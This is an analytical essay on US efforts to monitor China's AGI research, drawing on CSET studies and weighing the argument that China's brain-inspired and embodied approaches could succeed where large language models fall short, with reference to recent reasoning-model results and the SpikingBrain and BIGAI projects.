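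The 850 papers support the first premise, at least by showing that relevant research is under way. The second depends partly on the forecast about self-improving AI, but the argument works without that forecast. The 2023 authors also expect better robots, faster decisions and more effective influence operations, and any of these would give a rival government reason to pay attention.

Wuhan is the best evidence for the third premise, because signs of the city's rise were public before anyone at CSET put them together. On the fourth, Hannas and colleagues argued in 2022 that no intelligence agency was suited to the job and that joint task forces tend to last only months. China, by contrast, has monitored foreign science through open sources since 1958 and, by their account, employs 100,000 people to do it.

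They proposed a small team of eleven people, including several fluent readers of Chinese, a data scientist and an editor, preferably working in an unclassified setting. The 2023 study recommends a professional staff shared among federal agencies, universities and policy institutes, and the 2024 study recommends a global consortium. In 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued that comparisons of data, chips, talent and energy assume both countries are pursuing the same approach, so anyone who tracks only these measures could miss progress on a different one.

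The 2023 recommendations also go beyond surveillance. The authors welcome contact with Chinese scientists, including on AI safety, and want both countries to keep their research visible to each other. They warn that closing off journals leads to false assumptions, and cite the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief around 1960 that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. A government that can't read its rival's research openly will probably try to steal it, which leads to more of the work being done in secret. The authors are also wary of an unrestrained race, one-sided limits on AGI development, and agreements that nobody can verify.

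Some of these aims are in tension. The 2022 report proposed passing evidence of harmful technology transfers to the authorities, while the 2023 study proposed recording Chinese scientists' foreign ties as a basis for outreach. Chinese scientists who knew that one system might serve both purposes could reasonably hesitate to respond to that outreach.

### Objections

The authors concede that the most important work may be secret, and they present open sources as a supplement to secret intelligence. Gaps in the open record can also be evidence, since their list of warning signs includes the disappearance of a researcher or a line of research. But someone would notice a researcher's disappearance only if they were already following that person, and a gap can have innocent causes.

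Access is also a worry, because the 2023 team read CNKI through Georgetown's library subscription and so depended on a Chinese company's willingness to sell to foreigners. In April 2023, CNKI suspended many foreign universities' access to some of its collections, including theses. A monitoring team would need other sources in case CNKI cut off access to journals too.

Publication counts can also mislead. They reward quantity and favor universities over companies, which may have less reason to publish. None of the twelve most prolific institutions in the 2023 study is a company, although Chinese companies have built many of the country's leading models. The authors respond that experts read the papers and that the watchboard also covers news, websites and investment. This addresses the problem well for the watchboard but less well for the 2023 study, whose numerical findings are nearly all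 counts of papers, people and institutions.

The hardest objection to answer is that talk of a race may help to create one. Contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asked whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the rapid, competitive race itself. It is also unclear whether China is running the race that Americans have in mind. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole focus more on several different AI races.

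The authors reply that good information prevents overreaction. In 2022 they listed protection against hype among their reasons for monitoring, and warned that alarmed officials might otherwise start a dangerous and unnecessary arms race. This argument is persuasive in principle, and the missile gap is a fair example. But their language doesn't always help. The 2022 report ends by linking the survival of liberal democracy to the ability to monitor China's technology, and the 2025 report refers to "the race to achieve GAI". The 2022 authors also acknowledge that they began with China partly because China topics attract funding. A monitoring team would be more likely to calm fears if it measured American research in the same way and published its findings even when they were unremarkable.

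### What the United States does now

The US government has moved partway toward the monitoring these studies call for. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends that agencies monitor "foreign frontier AI projects that may have national security implications". Oliver Guest of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the recommendation. He wrote that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch many policymakers completely off guard, although some open sources had noted the company's importance months earlier. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests the most advanced American and foreign models, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Because these tests require a finished model, they can't give warning of research that hasn't yet produced one.

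The law that most closely matches the authors' concerns is the U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defense act. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials by April 2026 to assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. The committee must also analyze technologies that could lead to AGI, including neuromorphic computing and applications of cognitive science, so its remit extends well beyond language models. Its report is due by January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate expires at the end of that year.

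*Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) proposed a more permanent arrangement. The amendment, which a North Carolina congressman proposed for the following year's defense act, would create a Pentagon team to "continuously monitor" progress toward AGI in China and other adversary countries. The team would draw on intelligence agencies' reporting, keep a classified database and write classified assessments at least once a year, with a focus on military uses.

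Hannas and colleagues had asked for a more open effort, in which Chinese-language researchers could share their findings with scientists and companies. A classified team could see more than these researchers can, but outsiders couldn't check its conclusions, and it would do little for the mutual openness that the 2023 study recommends. Diplomacy has gone further toward that openness. The American and Chinese heads of state agreed in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) from CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University.

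## The case against relying on large language models alone

Monitoring Chinese laboratories matters most if they are working on something American companies have neglected. In their January 2025 study, Hannas, Riesenhuber and their colleagues argue that they are. They argue that LLMs may never lead to AGI, though they do not predict that LLMs will fail. They also argue that American and European companies have pursued LLMs almost exclusively, while China has pursued several approaches.

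### The argument

An AGI has to reason and to tell facts from fabrications, and the authors say an LLM has no explicit mechanism for either. It learns which tokens tend to follow which. The weights that let it recall a real court case also let it compose a plausible fake one, and nothing in its design distinguishes the two. The authors say the brain, by contrast, stores facts separately from guesses. They cite a 2024 study in *Nature* as evidence that false answers, or "hallucinations", become more likely as models grow. They also cite a 2023 paper on reasoning by Tang Xiaojuan, Zhu Songchun and colleagues, who concluded that LLMs rely on the meanings of words rather than on manipulating symbols. The authors think LLMs' vast memory for text has hidden how weak their reasoning is.

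Developers had already tried several fixes. Chain-of-thought prompting has a model write out intermediate steps before it answers, and "tree-of-thoughts" has it explore several lines of reasoning. The authors grant that these methods help, and guess that chain-of-thought explains the better results of o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024. But they say a core "reasoning engine" is still missing, and compare the fixes to whack-a-mole. They also object that no theory explains why reasoning should emerge from predicting the next word. That is a weak reason for doubt, since engineers often get neural networks to work before anyone can explain why.

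The case for looking to the brain draws on earlier advances in AI. Deep learning borrowed its layers from the brain's sensory processing. Reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn rewards, resembles the way brains learn strategies. Together they made AlphaGo possible, the program that beat human champions at Go. AlphaGo is a good example, though it also relied on tree search, an ordinary computer science technique. It came from DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, so it doesn't suggest that Western companies overlook brain-inspired ideas.

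The authors nevertheless think these companies have since formed a "monoculture". Venture capitalists put more than $36 billion into generative AI in 2023, over twice as much as the year before. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, complained that LLMs had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". The authors say commercial pressure has also made it harder for American academics to pursue other approaches. *The Giant Hippocampus*, from July 2026, repeats the complaint but blames the economics of graphics chips, which are built for the large matrix multiplications that transformers need. If that explanation is right, the same pressure should affect Chinese laboratories that use these chips.

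The last premise is that China's government supports several paths to general AI. In May 2023, Beijing's city government called for "new paths" to general AI, including embodied and brain-inspired systems. In March 2024, Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, said China must explore general AI in multiple ways. The next month, a Beijing district with more than 1,300 AI companies published a plan for embodied AI. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, also describes a Shanghai program from April 2025 that names embodied and brain-inspired intelligence among the subfields of AGI. The authors conclude that China may have an advantage if LLMs disappoint.

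The authors' first recommendation, government support for a wider range of research, doesn't depend on all of this. A government could fund alternatives as insurance even if it expected LLMs to succeed. But how much it should spend depends on how likely LLMs are to fall short, which depends in turn on whether the premises about what they can't do are right.

### What the Chinese scientists want

Most of the scientists quoted in the study want to add to LLMs. The scaling law is the rule of thumb that networks get better with more parameters, data and computing power. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua University professor who founded the LLM company Zhipu, says it "still has a long way to go", but he doubts that scale is enough and thinks models must also be embodied in the world. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, likewise expects scaling to keep working, and wants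 to combine LLMs with brain-inspired and embodied systems. Xu Bo and the neuroscientist Pu Muming think that interacting with an environment would help LLMs grow toward AGI. They also want to improve or replace backpropagation, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, with rules closer to how synapses learn.

Zhu Songchun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) thinks LLMs are a dead end. He says that expanding existing models cannot produce general AI, and compares China's achievements with them to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the moon. Zeng Yi, who builds spiking neural networks, believes that AI can be truly meaningful and beneficial to people only if it mirrors the structure of the brain and the mechanisms of evolution.

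American companies could agree with Tang and Huang and still largely continue their current work of adding images, tools and robots to their models. Only Zhu and Zeng imply that the companies' basic approach is wrong. The authors report "a high degree of skepticism" among leading Chinese scientists, but they chose whom to quote and did not survey the field, so it is unclear how many share Zhu and Zeng's view.

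The quotations are also old, all dating from between October 2022 and July 2024, before o1. Zhu, at least, hasn't changed his mind. Xiao Chunfang (2026), in *WAIC 2026｜朱松纯：通用智能，必须先回答“何以为人”*, reports a July 2026 speech in which Zhu listed three mistaken ideas that have misdirected the industry's resources: equating LLMs with AGI, faith in scaling, and "Oppenheimer-style marketing", his term for attracting investors with talk of AI's dangers.

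### The evidence from research papers

The authors also looked for papers by Chinese researchers that addressed the weaknesses of LLMs. They found 35 by searching CSET's databases for work since 2021 that mentioned both AGI and LLMs, and 43 more on the web. The lead analyst rejected 15 of the 78 as off topic. The study's subject-matter expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24.

Several of the 24 papers try to improve LLMs rather than replace them. They cover more efficient fine-tuning, adaptation to specialized fields, better prompts and more controllable output. In another, an economist welcomes ChatGPT as an opportunity for social science research. Others examine the models' faults, including a survey of hallucination and a test of whether models understand long documents. The clearest alternatives are in two papers on spiking networks from Zeng's group and one, co-written by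 Xu Bo, on a brain-inspired remedy for catastrophic forgetting, a network's tendency to lose old skills as it learns new ones.

The papers confirm that Chinese scientists know what is wrong with LLMs and are working on it. They are weaker evidence that those scientists have turned away from LLMs, because people who build these models study the same faults, and the sample includes researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Tencent. The sample is also far smaller than the 2023 study's 850 papers and, like that study, has no American papers for comparison.

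### Zhu's AI with built-in values

Zhu objects to LLMs partly on the grounds that they have no reason to do anything. He says a general AI must handle tasks nobody defined in advance, generate its own tasks, and take its direction from values rather than data. A household robot built this way would notice water on the floor, judge that someone might slip, and decide to wipe it up without a command. BIGAI's proposed test of general AI therefore covers values as well as vision, language, cognition, movement and learning. It has five levels of value, from "elementary self-value" to "group value".

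He also presents this as an answer to the safety problem. He argues that people trust one another when they believe in each other's ability and share the same values, and that large models don't meet the second condition.

Riesenhuber and his co-authors see three attractions in the proposal. It gives an AI a motive to explore and learn, which Zhu thinks general intelligence requires. It builds in a requirement to behave well, instead of correcting a model's answers afterwards. And it could reassure Chinese leaders who fear that LLMs, whose outputs are hard to censor, will undermine their rule. They write that an AI with the Party's values "reinforces State ideology, potentially forever".

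The third attraction is the authors' inference, since the remarks they quote from Zhu are about human values, the economy and people's livelihoods, not Party doctrine. The inference is plausible, and Johnson separately argues that success would bind AGI to the Party's system of government. But China's government issued rules for generative AI services in 2023, and Chinese companies have kept releasing models under them, so political control is not a strong reason for the state to abandon LLMs.

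It is also unclear whether built-in values would be safer. Someone still has to specify them, and a machine that chooses its own tasks could act on a misunderstanding before anyone noticed. The authors cite a study in which the same LLM answered the same ethical dilemma differently in different languages. That is a fair criticism of LLMs, but the authors offer no comparable test of a system like Zhu's.

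### Reasoning models and the Riemann hypothesis

Later events have weakened the premise about reasoning the most. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

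The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic. Rubinstein's own checks also confirmed the corresponding, more general hypothesis for Dirichlet *L*-functions.

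Alpöge supplied some of the reasoning himself. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays *Quanta Magazine*'s account of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. But *Quanta* contrasts this with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. In September, OpenAI had also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had written it out in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

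These results refute the claim that LLMs would still be unable to reason well with step-by-step methods. A Lean proof consists entirely of rule-based symbol manipulation, the skill LLMs supposedly lacked. If no part of Claude counts as a "reasoning engine", then reasoning at the highest level of mathematics doesn't require one.

The claim about hallucination holds up better. Lean rejects false steps, so a model can make many mistakes and still reach a correct proof. Most questions have no such checker, so a model that proves theorems with Lean might still invent a court case. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is little evidence of how often it would do so.

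### Whether these are still LLMs alone

A defender of the 2025 study could reply that these systems are no longer LLMs alone. Developers still begin by training a reasoning model to predict text, but then give it problems with checkable answers and use reinforcement learning to strengthen whatever led to correct ones. Many such models can also run code, search the web or call a proof checker. The authors expected plug-in programs to fix some weaknesses, such as basic arithmetic, and observed that a network of specialized systems would be more like the brain.

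The reply has some force. Reinforcement learning is one of the brain-inspired ideas the authors praised in AlphaGo, and its success in reasoning models supports their view that such ideas are useful. But the reply supports this part of their argument while weakening another. The authors may well have been right that scaling up a network trained only to predict text was not enough, but if that is what "LLM" means, the leading American companies are not relying on LLMs alone. The authors' examples of LLMs were o1, Gemini, Claude and Llama, so they used the word more broadly, for the systems those companies actually build. In that sense there may be a monoculture, but its systems can reason.

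### What the new results leave open

The authors' own definition of AGI includes continual learning, which mathematical proofs don't test. A model can use new information while it is in the context window, the text the model can take in at once, but developers generally have to train the model again before it can retain that information permanently. People learn from each day's experience without such retraining, and brain research may still help with this problem.

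Energy use is also an open problem. The brain uses only 25 watts, and a model's ability to prove a theorem doesn't show that it does so efficiently. This objection differs from the one about reasoning, because an AGI that used a lot of energy would still be an AGI, and it could help its owners design a more efficient one.

Embodiment is harder to judge because the scientists mean different things by it. The mathematical results are strong evidence against the claim that a mind needs a body to reason abstractly. They don't bear on the claim that a machine has to act in the world to learn how to handle objects or cope in a crowded street. Embodiment isn't among the skills in the authors' definition of general AI, though it may be the best way to acquire some of them. Researchers would have to demonstrate that with robots.

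### Where China's effort goes

China's resources are less evenly spread than the 2025 argument suggests. In their 2022 report, Hannas and colleagues wrote that data-heavy approaches were the main focus of resources "both in China and globally". The Beijing measures of May 2023 have a similar balance, with LLMs the subject of the first four of five items in the section that calls for new paths. Hannas roughly estimates that alternatives receive 30 to 40 percent of the government's AGI spending, which would still leave most of the money for LLMs, and his estimate doesn't include company spending.

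China's strongest public models are LLMs too. DeepSeek's R1, released in the same month as the 2025 study, is an LLM trained to reason with reinforcement learning. Johnson describes it as the first Chinese model widely seen as a credible breakthrough at the frontier. Xiaojing (2026), in *朱松纯：中国AI产业，不要被“马斯克信仰”带偏*, recalls that large models and scaling were the main focus of China's main AI conference for years, while Zhu stayed away from 2019 until 2026.

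Limited resources may also explain some of the diversity. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Kyle Chan attributes the different priorities of Chinese developers to both government policy and constraints on the industry. In other work for Brookings, he notes that Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. A country that can't match such spending has good reason to look for cheaper methods, whether or not it doubts that LLMs lead to AGI.

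### Brain-inspired and embodied systems since 2025

The best-documented new Chinese system is SpikingBrain, from the Institute of Automation, which Xu Bo directs. It differs from an ordinary LLM in two ways (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *SpikingBrain*).

The first was attention, which a transformer uses to relate each token to the earlier ones. Attention normally compares every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. In their seven-billion-parameter model, half the layers keep a running summary of fixed size, and the other half compare each token with only about the previous 4,000. With an input of four million tokens, the model starts its answer more than 100 times sooner.

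The team's other change, drawn from neuroscience, was to convert the numbers passing through the network into counts of spikes. About 69 percent of these counts are zero. A suitable chip could skip the zeros and replace multiplication with addition. To make this work in a large model, the team left out the gradual leak of charge that standard models of spiking neurons include.

The team built this model by converting Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM from Alibaba, and training it further on roughly 2 percent of the data that a comparable model built from scratch would need. They trained it on hundreds of Chinese-made MetaX chips, which is itself an achievement.

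In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B, in under 7,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 chips. The converted model kept more than 95 percent of the original's performance on general benchmarks and started answering four-million-token inputs about ten times faster. In simulation, the spiking method cut a chip's power use by nearly half compared with ordinary eight-bit arithmetic.

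These efficiency gains are useful and directly relevant to the energy problem. They don't show a new route to AGI, because the abilities come from the underlying LLM and converting it slightly reduces them. The speed on very long sequences comes mainly from the changes to attention, and developers of ordinary LLMs use similar shortcuts. The power savings still depend on chips that process spikes.

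The project does support the authors' claim that the Chinese state pays for unfashionable research. Zhao (2026), in *一支青年团队的“非主流”探索*, describes long-term public funding that spared its leader, Li Guoqi, from constantly searching for grants. Li still says the approach is far from truly working. Brain-inspired hardware is also being used to run LLMs. IT Home's *国内首个国产 GPU + 类脑芯片大模型异构混合推理系统发布* (2026) announced a system that runs large models on a mix of Chinese graphics chips and brain-inspired chips, with more than twice the price-performance of similar clusters that lack brain-inspired chips.

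BIGAI makes bolder claims for its agent, Tong Tong. Xiao Chunfang reports that the third generation came first in an authoritative evaluation and beat GPT-5 and other foreign models on six tasks. Xiao names neither the evaluation nor the tasks, and GPT-5 was almost a year old by then. BIGAI has designed its own test of general AI, so it may have run this evaluation itself. The institute has also built a simulator of city life from anonymized data on about a million people, which officials in Wuhan use for work such as traffic planning, and one of its robots won an event at a humanoid robot competition. These are practical successes, but none of them shows that an agent driven by values is more general than an LLM.

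Embodied AI has much broader support. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer write in *Embodied AI* (2025) that Beijing expects true dominance in AI to come from machines that act on their own in the physical world. CSET's December 2025 report, which Riesenhuber did not co-write, describes large innovation centers in coastal provinces and recommends that the United States benchmark China's claims. That advice is sensible, since BIGAI's claims are hard to check. But China could want better robots for its factories without regarding them as a path to AGI.

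### The comparison with solar panels

Hannas and colleagues cite solar power as an example of what state support could achieve. China's government decided early this century to lead the industry and invested accordingly, and the country now makes at least 75 percent of the world's solar panels. They suggest that a strategic investment in alternatives to LLMs "may repeat this success".

But solar cells already worked when China made that decision. The task was to make them better and cheaper in enormous numbers, and everyone could measure progress by efficiency and price. Nobody knows which alternative to LLMs would lead to AGI, or whether any would. The other examples, batteries and electric cars, were also working technologies that needed scaling up. If anything, the history of solar power resembles the American bet on LLMs, in which companies spend heavily to scale up something that already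 works.

A lead in software may also be harder to keep. A competitor who wants to make solar panels needs factories and suppliers, whereas anyone can download SpikingBrain's code. The solar industry does show that China's government can support an industry through years of poor returns. If one of the alternatives worked, China might be very good at scaling it up, but the solar example is no reason to think China would find it first.
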